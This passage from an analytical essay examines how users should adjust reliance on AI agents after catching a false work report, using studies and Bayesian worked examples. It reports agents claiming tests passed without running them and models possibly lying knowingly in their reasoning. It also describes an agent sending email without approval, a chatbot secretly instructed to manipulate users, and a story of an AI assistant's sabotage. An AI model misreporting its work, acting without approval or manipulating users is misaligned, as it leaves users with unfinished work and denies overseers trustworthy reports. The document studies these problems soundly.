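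These patterns were the same for the human and the robot, although with 22 students in each group the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Kox and colleagues also suggest that the two virtual characters, who said little, may not have seemed different enough. The guide who chose the faster route admitted it, so the study is more about deliberate risk-taking, honestly explained, than about dishonesty.

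Two studies from Utrecht University, which tested larger sets of repairs, support the distinction. In the laboratory experiment *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), integrity violations did more damage to moral trust in a robot, and competence violations affected trust in its performance. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), an online experiment, found that moral violations reduced both moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than performance violations did. Compensation was the most effective of the five responses it compared. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a robot departed from a person's instructions and then explained itself. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least.

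Users therefore seem to distinguish a machine's mistakes from its apparent misconduct, at least when they are told which one occurred. In most of these experiments, the machine itself gave the explanation, and participants could not check it. This is a serious problem for applying the results to an agent that has just misreported its work. When the agent says "I misread the log", it is again describing what it did, and a user who has stopped believing such descriptions cannot simply accept this one.

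### Three causes of one false report

The report that all tests passed could have several causes. Suppose first that the agent looked for the test results, opened a file left over from last week's run, and reported that everything had passed. The record of its work would show that it opened the old file and never started the tests. This looks like a competence failure triggered by the old file. The user could delete the file and set the task again. If the agent then runs the tests, this explanation gains support. An agent that confuses old results with new ones should also sometimes make the opposite error and report a failure that someone has since fixed.

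Alternatively, training may have taught the agent to sound as if it had finished the work. Developers often train models by rewarding the answers that human or automated graders prefer. If graders like confident summaries and rarely check them, training can favour reports of success whether or not the work supports them. In that case, the record might show edits to the code followed by the report, with no tests or test results. But an agent that planned to run the tests and lost track during a long session could leave the same kind of record, so the user could not tell from one case which had happened.

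Many false claims might come from a habit of overstating success that the agent learned in training. An agent with this habit would err mostly in one direction, and most of the false claims in Yang and colleagues' catalogue did overstate success. But users also have more reason to challenge an agent that claims too much than one that claims too little, so this pattern is weak evidence about training.

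The most troubling possibility is that the agent's reasoning shows it knew its claim was false. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an agent could write there that the tests have not been run, then report that they passed. Most people would call that a lie if a colleague did it. The user will find the remark only if the product displays the reasoning, and some products show only a summary or nothing at all. Without the remark, the user can't tell this case from one in which the agent had merely learned to sound finished, because the list of edits and the unsupported report are the same in both. Finding no such remark in the reasoning is not reassuring either, because written reasoning may omit things that affected the answer.

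Questioning the agent does little to distinguish a mistake from a lie. Greenblatt's agents readily reported unfinished work when he asked, but an agent might do so because it checked again, because a direct question prompts a more careful answer than a request for a summary, or because it had the information all along. Most users who call a false report a mistake or a lie therefore have little evidence for their explanation.

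### Can an agent without intentions be dishonest?

It might seem that users could skip this detective work, on the ground that software cannot be dishonest. The argument runs as follows:

1. An integrity violation requires an intention, such as the intention to deceive.
2. AI agents have no intentions.
3. Therefore every false claim by an agent is a competence failure.

Some research supports the view that an AI agent cannot lie. Schweitzer and colleagues define deception as intentional, and Mayer and colleagues apply the term "trust" only to parties that seem to act of their own will. Kox and colleagues state that AI agents lack intentions and that an agent's choices reflect how people programmed it. On this view, a developer who feels lied to has misunderstood what the agent is, and should respond as they would to any other faulty tool.

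Even if agents cannot commit integrity violations, however, it does not follow that their false claims come from a lack of ability. Greenblatt's agents could describe their unfinished work accurately when asked, so they had the ability and had not used it. Competence could reasonably be defined to include using an ability reliably, but that definition removes much of the reason for treating competence failures leniently. People forgive a skilled accountant's bad day because they expect it to be an exception, which they cannot expect of an agent that regularly announces success without checking.

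Users also attribute dishonesty to machines, regardless of the theory. Participants in the robot game mostly agreed that Echo had lied to them, with an average rating of 5.56 on a seven-point scale. Even those who heard Echo blame the wrong button and apologise averaged 5.05. The more strongly people agreed, the less they trusted the robot. The first premise is therefore wrong for predicting how users will behave. Their behaviour depends on whether they see an intention, or at least something they are prepared to call a lie.

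A defender of the argument can answer that these users are mistaken or speaking loosely. Echo broke a promise, and people may call that lying without having any view about a robot's mind. Sebo and colleagues did not ask whether users thought Echo had meant to deceive. Kox and colleagues also cite work suggesting that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines by their results, although their own experiment found no such difference. This reply has some force as advice about what users should believe, but a company cannot infer from it that customers will treat a false report as a harmless malfunction.

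A stronger objection is that agents' lack of intentions makes little difference. Suppose an agent ends every task by writing that all tests pass, without ever running them, and is right nine times out of ten because its code would have passed. Its correct statements don't show that it checks anything, because it would have written the same sentence whether or not the code worked. A user who learns of the habit should give the correct reports no more credit than the incorrect one. People treat a known liar's true statements the same way, and the reasoning does not depend on the agent's intentions.

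If an agent tends to report success regardless of the facts, its reports can become worthless to users even if it never intends to deceive them. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" shows the same reading however much fuel is left. Nobody accuses the gauge of dishonesty, which is a good reason not to blame the agent. But a driver who knows the gauge is stuck ignores it even when the tank is full.

The evidence on whether real agents have such a tendency is mixed. In the experiments with failing tools, a clear error signal was enough to make agents report honestly, which suggests that the agents without one had been misinformed. The reports in Greenblatt's long runs look more like a habit of claiming success.

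The second premise also casts doubt on an agent's apologies and promises. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) raises the objection that apologizing requires beliefs and intentions, so a chatbot's words of regret may not be an apology at all. Anyone who excuses an agent from lying because it has no intentions should, for the same reason, doubt that it can be sorry or make a promise. The user could still learn something from the agent's account of the error, but would have to treat it as more output from the same faulty system.

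Lee and See, like Kox and colleagues, attribute the intentions behind a machine to the people who design it. Those people may not have intended false reports, which can result from rewarding confident ones. But if a company knows that its agent often claims to have run tests when it hasn't, and still advertises the agent's reports as reliable, its customers have grounds to complain of dishonesty, whether or not the agent itself intended to deceive them.

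## How far one discovery should lower reliance

A user who cannot tell whether a false report was a mistake or a lie still has to decide how much of the agent's next work to check. Checking everything wastes time if false reports are rare, and checking nothing lets many errors through if they are common. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) call reliance calibrated when it minimises the total expected loss, given the evidence so far. By that standard, a user overreacts to a discovered falsehood if the extra checking is a greater burden than the errors it is likely to prevent, and underreacts by skipping checks that would have been a smaller burden than the errors.

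### What "done" is worth

A false self-description can leave the user with unfinished work, and it also makes it harder for the user to tell which work is unfinished. Suppose two agents each finish 800 of 1,000 tasks and say "done" after 98% of those. One also says "done" after 10 of its 200 unfinished tasks, and the other after 120.

| Tasks out of 1,000 | 5% agent | 60% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, agent says "done" | 784 | 784 |
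| Finished, agent does not say "done" | 16 | 16 |
| Unfinished, agent says "done" | 10 | 120 |
| Unfinished, agent does not say "done" | 190 | 80 |

The two agents do equally good work, but one marks 5% of its unfinished tasks "done" and the other marks 60%. Each leaves 200 tasks unfinished. A user who follows up every task not marked "done" will find 190 of the first agent's unfinished tasks but only 80 of the second's. The second agent's other 120 are mixed in with 784 finished tasks that are also marked "done".

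Bayes' rule gives the chance that a task is finished once the agent has said "done":

P(finished | "done") = P("done" | finished) × P(finished) ÷ P("done")

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784 for both agents. P("done") is 0.784 plus the probability of a false claim, which is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 for the 5% agent and 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 for the 60% agent. When the 5% agent reports "done", the task is finished 0.784 ÷ 0.794 = 98.7% of the time. For the 60% agent, the figure is 0.784 ÷ 0.904 = 86.7%. Since 80% of tasks get finished anyway, the user learns very little from the 60% agent's report.

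An average over real agents falls between these two, although some models do worse than the 60% agent. In the customer-service tests in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, agents succeeded in 8,146 of 9,876 conversations and claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 failures. If they also claimed success whenever they succeeded, their claims were true about 93% of the time. Counting every failure with an ambiguous closing message as a false claim would lower the figure to 89%.

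A user who has caught one false "done" may wonder whether the agent reports "done" after 60% of its failures or after 5%. Accurate reports of success don't help the user tell, because both agents produce them equally often, so the user needs to see how the agent behaves when it fails. A false "done" is 12 times as likely from the 60% agent (0.60 ÷ 0.05). An honest report that a task is unfinished is about 2.4 times as likely from the 5% agent (0.95 ÷ 0.40), so it takes three such reports to outweigh one false "done".

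### How one falsehood changes the estimate

Users can estimate an agent's rate of false reports and revise the estimate as they check its reports. A standard tool for this is the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate with two numbers. Here the first works like a count of false reports and the second like a count of true ones. The estimated rate is the first number divided by the sum of both.

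Suppose a user's experience with an agent is equivalent to having seen one false report in 20, represented by a Beta(1,19) prior. The user's estimate of the chance that the next report is false is then 5%. If they catch the agent in a falsehood, the distribution becomes Beta(2,19) and the estimate rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%. The estimated risk has almost doubled, but the user should still expect about nine in ten reports to be true.

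A second user has no experience with the agent and starts from Beta(1,1), which treats every rate of false reports from 0% to 100% as equally likely. They check three reports and find one false, which puts their estimate of the rate at 40%. Both users have caught one false report, but the second has good reason to be much more wary.

An agent's past reports justify confidence in it only if someone checked them, because a false report that nobody checked would have looked the same as a true one. A user who has taken fifty reports on faith, and finds the first one they check to be false, should not count the other forty-nine in the agent's favour. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, they should estimate that 2/3 of the agent's reports are false. The exception is a report whose falsehood would have come to light without a check, such as a claim that a much-visited web page works. If nobody complains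 about the page, that is some evidence that the report was true.

The starting belief can also come from published figures. Yang and colleagues found that 37.24% of reports contained a false or unsupported claim, and someone who started from that figure would be cautious before any discovery.

### When a check is worth its cost

A report is worth checking when the chance that it is false, multiplied by the loss from accepting a false one, exceeds the time or money spent on the check. If rerunning the tests takes 5 minutes and accepting a false report leads to an hour of repairs, checking is worthwhile when the chance that the report is false exceeds 5/60, or about 8.3%.

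Before the discovery, the first user's estimate of 5% made the expected loss 3 minutes per report, so accepting reports unchecked was reasonable. At 9.5%, the expected loss is 5.7 minutes, and checking becomes worthwhile. Three checked reports that turn out to be true lower the estimate to 2/24, exactly the threshold, and a fourth lowers it to 2/25, or 8%. The second user starts from 2/5 and needs 20 true reports to reach 2/25. The first user therefore spends 20 minutes checking before being confident enough to stop, and the second spends 100.

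If the first user's next check exposes another false report, the estimate rises to 3/22, and it then takes 15 accurate reports to bring the estimate below the threshold.

The stakes can matter more than the discovery. If a false report about a payment system would waste ten hours, the threshold for checking falls to 1/120, and the first user should have been checking all along. If a wrongly coloured button takes ten minutes to fix, the threshold is 1/2, and neither user should spend five minutes checking, even right after the discovery.

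This rule considers only the report in hand, but checking that report also helps the user judge later ones. A user who stops checking when their estimate is 8% will keep that estimate however the agent behaves, which is a reason to keep checking occasionally. Chu and Huang give a similar case in which a planner can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost in the first round, 1.837 against 1.860. But it reveals only whether at least one route worked, whereas following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right. Over three rounds, starting with one adviser lowers the expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681.

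The same reasoning rules out some checks. If a user would rerun the tests before a release regardless of what the log contains, reading the log first wastes time unless it helps with some other decision.

### What the calculation assumes

These counts assume that checks never miss a false report, that reports are independent of one another, and that the agent stays the same.

Many checks miss errors. When Yang and colleagues asked an AI model to find any unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 59.71% of them, and about a fifth of the claims it flagged were actually faithful. FaithDetector, their purpose-built checker, caught 86.98%. Suppose a check catches 60% of false reports and raises no false alarms. The first user would then need six clean results instead of four to bring the estimate below 1/12, and the second would need 34 instead of 20. The check would also prevent only 60% of the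 loss, so spending five minutes on it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a false report exceeded 5/36, or about 14%. With a 9.5% chance, the first user would do better to find a more reliable check or skip checking.

Reports aren't independent when they share a cause. If an agent reads the same outdated results file three times and produces three false reports, the user learns little more from all three than from one. Similarly, twenty accurate reports on easy tasks are weak evidence of how accurately the agent will report failing at a hard one. Users can also overestimate how often the agent's reports are false if they check only the ones that look suspicious, since those are probably false more often than the rest.

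Some AI models seem to react more strongly to failures that come close together. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a game in which models had to spend a coin to check a teammate's answer. After the teammate failed in two adjacent games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57.3% of its checks at that teammate's puzzle. When the two failures were far apart, the share was 23.7%, close to the 25% that an even spread over four puzzles would give. Simply counting failures would treat the two histories alike. If adjacent failures are more likely to share a cause, they should, if anything, be weaker evidence of the teammate's general reliability, though they are a good reason to look for a fault that may still be there.

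A model update undermines the third assumption. The new version may report more or less accurately, and the user cannot tell which from the old counts. One compromise is to keep the estimate but give it less weight by halving both numbers. Beta(2,23) would become Beta(1,11.5), which still gives 8%. The next false report would then raise the estimate to 14.8% instead of 11.5%, so the user would learn about the new version faster. If the update changed how the agent tests its work, it is safer to start afresh on claims about testing. A user who does not hear about the update cannot make either adjustment, which is another reason for occasional checks.

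### Separate estimates for different claims

An agent's reliability also varies between kinds of work at any one time. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a partner does a small job of type X, then one of type Y, then a final job of type X. Its abilities at the two types are independent, and a software change after the first job affects only its ability at type X. The result of the Y job is therefore no evidence about how the final job will go.

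In the customer-service tests, on the same assumption as before, a claim of success was true about 99.6% of the time in telecom tasks but only 88–89% of the time in airline and retail tasks. The overall figure of 93% is therefore too low for telecom and too high for the other two.

Suppose a user has checked 30 of a coding agent's reports. Four of the ten about tests were false, and all twenty describing changes to the code were true. With a Beta(1,1) prior, pooling all the reports gives an estimated 5/32 (15.6%) chance that a report is false. That is above the 1/12 threshold, so the user would check every report. Separate estimates are 5/12 (42%) for reports about tests and 1/22 (4.5%) for descriptions of changes. The user should therefore check reports about tests and accept descriptions of changes without checking, which saves five minutes per description.

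The harm from believing a false claim also depends on the type of claim. Yang and colleagues point out that a wrong count may leave the work intact, while a false all-clear can end checking too early. In one of their cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to its summary line, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.

Splitting error estimates into too many categories leaves little evidence for each. A user with twelve checked reports and six categories has an average of only two reports per category. Separate estimates make sense when claims probably fail for different reasons or when the losses from errors differ greatly. The discovery bears mainly on claims about tests if the agent read an outdated results file, but on every claim of completion if it habitually announces success. A user who doesn't know the cause can raise the error estimate for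 related claims by less than the estimate for the kind of claim that proved false.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Experiments on AI advice usually compare what people did with whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have participants answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. They then calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer, out of all cases in which they were initially wrong and the advice was right.
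- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their right answer, out of all cases in which they were initially right and the advice was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tested 200 people on spotting fake hotel reviews, using a selection of reviews on which the AI was right half the time. They measured how often participants benefited from good advice (relative AI reliance) and how often they resisted bad advice (relative self-reliance). Someone who always recognised good and bad advice would score 100% on both. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without explanations of the advice and 38.87% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (71.87% and 69.45%). Participants were thus fairly good at resisting bad advice but missed most chances to benefit from good advice, which a single accuracy score would not have shown.

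The AI in that experiment misjudged hotel reviews but made no false claims about itself. The measures are also hard to apply to work reports, because a user seldom has an independent opinion about whether an agent ran its tests. Researchers could instead record the share of true reports that users accept and the share of false ones that they catch. They would still learn little about recovery after a discovery unless they followed users over time. Raees and Papangelis found that studies have rarely examined how reliance develops.

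Grading by results can also penalise sensible decisions. The first user was right to accept reports even though an estimated one in 20 would turn out badly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice was correct in each case, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was a good policy before the result was known.

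*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who uses Bayes' rule on the same information. It splits people's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

For example, suppose an agent writes 100 reports, 20 of them about tests, and all eight false reports are about tests. Two users each check 20 reports, so they rely on the agent to the same extent. The one who checks the test reports catches all eight false ones, while the one who picks at random catches between one and two on average. If each missed falsehood wastes an hour, the second user loses more than six hours on average. This is called discrimination loss, and telling the second user to trust the agent more or less would not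 address it.

### Healthy distrust

On this account, users can be right to distrust some of an agent's reports. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that people can trust and distrust the same system at once. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a justified, careful stance towards a particular use of AI. A developer might, for example, keep an agent's code but rerun its tests.

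They also argue that people can only distrust one thing by trusting something else. A doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis relies on their own clinical experience. A developer who doubts a work report relies on the log or the tests they run. Someone who can't read the log or run the tests may have good reason to be suspicious but no way to tell which reports to doubt.

Paaßen and colleagues' concept of healthy distrust covers more than error rates. An insurer's risk-scoring system might meet every technical standard, and customers could still distrust it because the insurer profits from high scores. The calculation that treats a false report only as lost time handles such cases poorly. Paaßen and colleagues accept that healthy distrust may lead people to use AI too little, and that many people lack the expertise it requires. Others can't act on their distrust, such as employees whose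 workplace rules require them to follow the system.

A more practical objection is that users don't update a Beta distribution after reading a work report. Better information alone may not help much. Chu and Huang tested seven AI models on decisions about relying on a partner, and six regularly paid for checks that cost more than they were worth. When the researchers supplied the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Human users may do better or worse, but they are unlikely to find the arithmetic easier.

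Users may not need to work out how far one discovery should lower their reliance. People already weigh effort against stakes. According to Raees and Papangelis, they are less likely to over-rely on AI when doing so could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Developers could also supply a starting estimate of the agent's reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether measured reliability figures improve users' trust calibration more than agents' own statements of confidence do. Where a check takes seconds, as in Fok and Weld's example of following a highlighted path through a maze, users can check every time.

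For slower checks, a rule such as "after a false report, check the next ten of the same kind" comes fairly close to the calculated answer. The first user needed only four checks, but the other six waste little over a minute in total, because each takes 5 minutes and prevents an expected loss of 4.8. The rule is too lax for the second user, who would stop at an estimate of 2/15, or 13%. Accepting each later report unchecked would then save 5 minutes but carry an expected loss of 8, for a net loss of half an hour over the next ten. With an unfamiliar agent, they should check twenty. Either user should restart the count after another false report or a model update, and keep checking any claim where an error would cause a very large loss.

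## Blanket distrust and the user's revised mental model

A rule such as "after a false report, check the next ten of the same kind" leaves the user to decide which reports are of the same kind. A developer who finds that an agent never ran the tests it reported on could come to doubt other claims of that kind, everything the agent says, its work on other tasks, or all AI systems.

Their distrust becomes blanket distrust when it extends to claims, tasks or systems that the unrun tests give little reason to doubt. Wide distrust is sometimes reasonable. If two products run on the same language model, a false report from one is a good reason to check the other. How far the doubt should spread depends on what caused the false report, but users decide partly by what they believe caused it.

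### How users revise their picture of the agent

Some users explain an AI's false statement in a way that leaves their trust intact. Wang, Anyi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating AI Fallibility*, told students that an AI called SAMI had inferred their personalities from a short self-introduction and would use the results to match them with teammates. The researchers had written the inferences themselves. They gave accurate descriptions to half of the 20 students they interviewed, and gave the other half descriptions that contradicted the students' answers to a personality test.

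The students reasoned as if SAMI worked like a machine, like a human or like magic. Wang and colleagues connect these ways of thinking to three reactions to the false descriptions: trusting them too much, rationalising them and forgiving them. In a follow-up experiment with 198 students, knowledge of AI affected how much a false description changed their trust in SAMI, but not how much it changed their view of its social qualities, such as likeability. SAMI misdescribed the users rather than itself, and most people know their own personality very well. A developer knows much less about what an agent did during a long session, and so may find it easier to explain away a false report.

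Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) found a similar range of responses in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). Among the 187 who used language models, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

Some of the 49% whose trust did not change may never have noticed a chatbot's error, since only 68% of users had knowingly encountered a hallucination. Others had been sceptical from the start, so their trust had little room to fall. The 31% who lost trust include people who lost it while filling in the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure," one wrote. This may be a reasonable correction, even though it sounds like blanket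 distrust. Someone who did not know that chatbots invent facts had a false belief about all of them, and one example was enough to show that it was false.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead most people to adjust their trust to the situation rather than adopt a blanket mistrust. One respondent would trust ChatGPT completely if a mistake did not matter, but only "70-80%" if the answer had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide what to check, but it doesn't help users predict where ChatGPT will go wrong, because the stakes don't affect an answer's accuracy. Users also need some idea of what causes the errors to know which claims to doubt.

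### One kind of claim, or everything the agent says

Doubting later claims of the same kind is usually reasonable if the user groups claims by how the agent arrives at them. The agent can only know that "all tests pass", "the program builds" or "the server starts" by running a command and reading the result. An agent that skipped this step once may skip it again, so a developer who rechecks only the tests checks too little. "I renamed the function in four files" is different because the agent can report its own edits without running anything.

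Even this narrow doubt can last too long. If the agent had read a leftover results file that the developer has since deleted, the developer should stop the extra checking after a series of accurate test reports.

A user is justified in doubting everything an agent says if the cause of its false statements is equally broad, such as a habit of announcing success. An agent that defends a false claim when the log contradicts it also gives the user grounds to doubt its explanations. But a user who ignored everything such an agent said would lose useful information. An agent that overstates its successes does not necessarily overstate its failures, so its reports of failure deserve more trust than its reports of success. The agent in the earlier example that marked 60% of its unfinished tasks "done" left 96 tasks unmarked. Of these, 80 (83%) were unfinished, compared with 20% of all its tasks.

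Doubts about an agent's honesty can also turn into doubts about its ability. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful aim, such as making risky financial decisions. After its third reply, 238 participants began to see warnings that identified its manipulative tactics and the hidden aims behind them. The other 250 saw none.

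After the conversation, the warned participants rated the chatbot as much less ethical than the others did (2.81 against 4.59 on a seven-point scale). They also rated it as less capable (4.09 against 5.09) and its advice as less accurate (3.76 against 4.91), although both groups had talked to the same chatbot. This wider doubt was reasonable here, because advice that serves someone else's aim is more likely to be wrong for the person receiving it. If a coding agent misreported its tests, it would be less reasonable to conclude that it also writes bad code, especially as the developer can run the tests to find out.

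### From one task to another

Doubts about an agent's reports carry over to other tasks more readily than doubts about its work. A coding agent that habitually reports success without running the tests may well also claim success without checking when it books a flight. That habit is much weaker evidence about whether it can draft a good email, which the user will probably read before sending. But the accuracy of an agent's reports can also vary by task, as it did in the customer-service tests described earlier.

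Research on older automation describes the same choice between narrow and wide doubt. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated systems. Which driver is right depends on the cause of the failure. If the cruise control and the emergency brake share a faulty radar, the driver should doubt both, but the brake may be fine if the fault is in the cruise control's own software.

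*System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009) tested whether people trust automated aids individually or as a group. Participants used two diagnostic aids at once, one perfectly reliable and the other unreliable. They tended to treat the two as a single unit, so the unreliable aid affected how they used the perfect one. Later studies with more aids found the same tendency. The unreliable aid gave wrong diagnoses and made no claims about its own work, but developers can make a similar mistake with coding agents. The language model writes the summary, while a separate program produces the test results. A developer who distrusts the whole product may disregard the recorded test results too, and so lose the best way to check the model's summary.

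Users who distrust an agent on one task do not always distrust it on others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. In one, OpenClaw wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student a draft. Trust in the agent averaged 3.10 out of 5 on that task and 3.80 to 3.95 on the other four. How much students wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. If the students did the tasks in the order listed, three of the better-rated tasks came after the email, so the bad experience did not visibly lower trust in later tasks.

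In the email incident, OpenClaw acted without approval but made no false statement about it. The scheduling task came closer to a misleading work report. Eight of the 20 students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file to their folder, and one complained that it "failed to mention" doing so. Trust on that task still averaged 3.85, but that average includes students who never noticed the file, and the omission did no harm. A false assurance about something important could therefore reduce trust much more.

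Task difficulty may also affect how far doubts spread. In an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people expect AI to find the same things hard as humans do, and so infer too much from its failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find hard. Laboratory experiments strongly supported the idea that people expect this similarity. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested an AI that gave parenting advice, and found that users drew strong conclusions from unhelpful answers when those answers were less like what a human would say.

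This probably matters a good deal for false self-descriptions. A human programmer can easily say whether they have run the tests, so if a colleague got this wrong, most people would hesitate to trust them with harder work. An agent may get it wrong and still write excellent code, because the two abilities are less closely linked in an agent than in a person. The same reasoning may explain why users believed the agent's report in the first place. Users who had watched it solve a difficult programming problem would naturally assume that it could write a simple summary.

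*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a related result by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants had a lower opinion of a predictive model's accuracy if it failed at supposedly easy tasks than if it failed at supposedly difficult or impossible ones. This result and the laboratory work by Dreyfuss and Raux concern people's expectations of an AI's performance. Someone can lower those expectations and still find the AI accurate enough to use.

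### From one agent to all AI systems

The strongest reason to extend doubts to another AI product is that it uses the same underlying model. A habit the model learned in training will probably appear in every product built on it, although the surrounding software can affect this, for example by signaling clearly when a tool fails. A weaker reason is that companies may train their models in similar ways. If rewarding confident summaries produces false reports at one company, it could do so at others.

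Neither reason justifies treating all AI systems alike. The earlier tests of customer-service and app agents showed that some models report failures as successes far more often than others. Switching from one of the worst models to one of the best would spare a user many of these false reports, but someone who distrusts all AI will never find this out.

People readily generalise from one AI system to others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on failures in government services, such as a wrong decision about welfare benefits. Participants generalised from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalised from one human official's failure to other officials. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems resemble one another more than people do. That belief is correct for copies of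 the same model but much less accurate for AI systems in general.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied misconduct instead of error. Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, on the day of an important deadline. The assistant either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment so that it could blame the damage for its late work. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally. The first experiment had 720 participants. In the second, which had 684, the assistant was named Ezal and participants rated all AIs and all humans.

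| Assistant in the story | Rating of the assistant: normal day | Rating of the assistant: sabotage | Group | Rating of the group: normal day | Rating of the group: sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human | 2.67 | 5.30 | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

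Sabotage by one AI made people think worse of all AIs, while sabotage by one human did not reliably change their view of humanity. In the first experiment, however, participants generalised about as much from one human assistant to human assistants in general as from one chatbot to chatbot assistants in general. This result fits poorly with Longoni and colleagues' finding. Manoli and colleagues suggest that personal assistants seem a fairly uniform group, whereas people know how varied humans are.

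The "double standard" is in how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general (3.61 against 4.15). But they had far less experience of AIs than of humans. Most adults have known many honest and dishonest people, so one more saboteur should hardly change their view of humans. Someone who has dealt with only a few AI systems has good reason to learn more from each, just as a user with no history with an agent should react more strongly to its first false report. Part of the spread of distrust that Manoli and colleagues found may therefore be ordinary learning from limited experience.

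The spread was also weaker for wider groups. In one experiment, the rise for chatbot assistants as a group was about three-fifths as large as the rise for the guilty chatbot. In the other, the rise for all AIs was about two-fifths as large as the rise for Ezal. This comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways. Both described deliberate sabotage by a fictional assistant, which most readers would judge more harshly than a false report about tests.

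Smith and colleagues found a similar change after people talked with a real chatbot. Participants rated AI assistants in general, also on a scale from 1 to 7, before the conversation and after the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden aim.

| Belief about AI assistants | No warnings: before | No warnings: after | Warnings: before | Warnings: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 | 5.04 | 5.22 | 4.84 |
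| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.61 | 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 | 4.52 | 4.83 | 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without checking | 3.29 | 2.99 | 3.47 | 3.07 |

Every rating fell, and only the drop from 4.60 to 4.54 was too small to be statistically reliable. Beliefs about honesty fell most, by 0.51 points without warnings and 0.57 with them, and beliefs about usefulness fell less. Participants seem to have judged honesty and usefulness somewhat separately, even when rating AI assistants in general.

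The experiment cannot show how much of the fall came from the discovery and how much from the conversation, because the chatbot manipulated every participant and all of them eventually learned of it. The study also had no comparison group that talked to an honest chatbot. The wider inference is only partly justified. The chatbot manipulated people because researchers had told it to, which shows that whoever controls an assistant's instructions can make it manipulate its users. That is a reason for some caution about any assistant with hidden instructions, but weak evidence that a particular one is manipulative.

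### Distrust without refusal

Because many people use AI they distrust, researchers need to measure distrust and use separately. The studies by Longoni and colleagues and by Manoli and colleagues recorded judgements about AI systems in written scenarios. Smith and colleagues also asked whether people planned to follow at least some of the chatbot's advice. Among participants who had seen no warnings, agreement fell from 4.24 to 3.63 out of 7 after they learned of the chatbot's harmful aim. Many apparently still saw some use in advice they knew came from a manipulative source. None of these studies followed participants to see whether they later used AI less.

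The best-known evidence of people refusing to rely on an algorithm comes from 2015, when Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion". Participants chose whether to tie their earnings to forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than the human. The Living Library, a digest of research, lists several causes of algorithm aversion, including a desire for agency and "asymmetrical forgiveness", which means reacting more strongly to an algorithm's errors than to a person's.

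Later findings make algorithm aversion look less like a general rule. Longoni and colleagues attribute the spread of distrust to the perceived similarity of AI systems rather than to a general dislike of algorithms. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people blamed an AI agent less than a human or a company for a decision that caused harm. Dietvorst and colleagues also offered an unusually easy choice, because a human forecast was available at no extra effort, whereas a developer who gives up a coding agent has to write the code.

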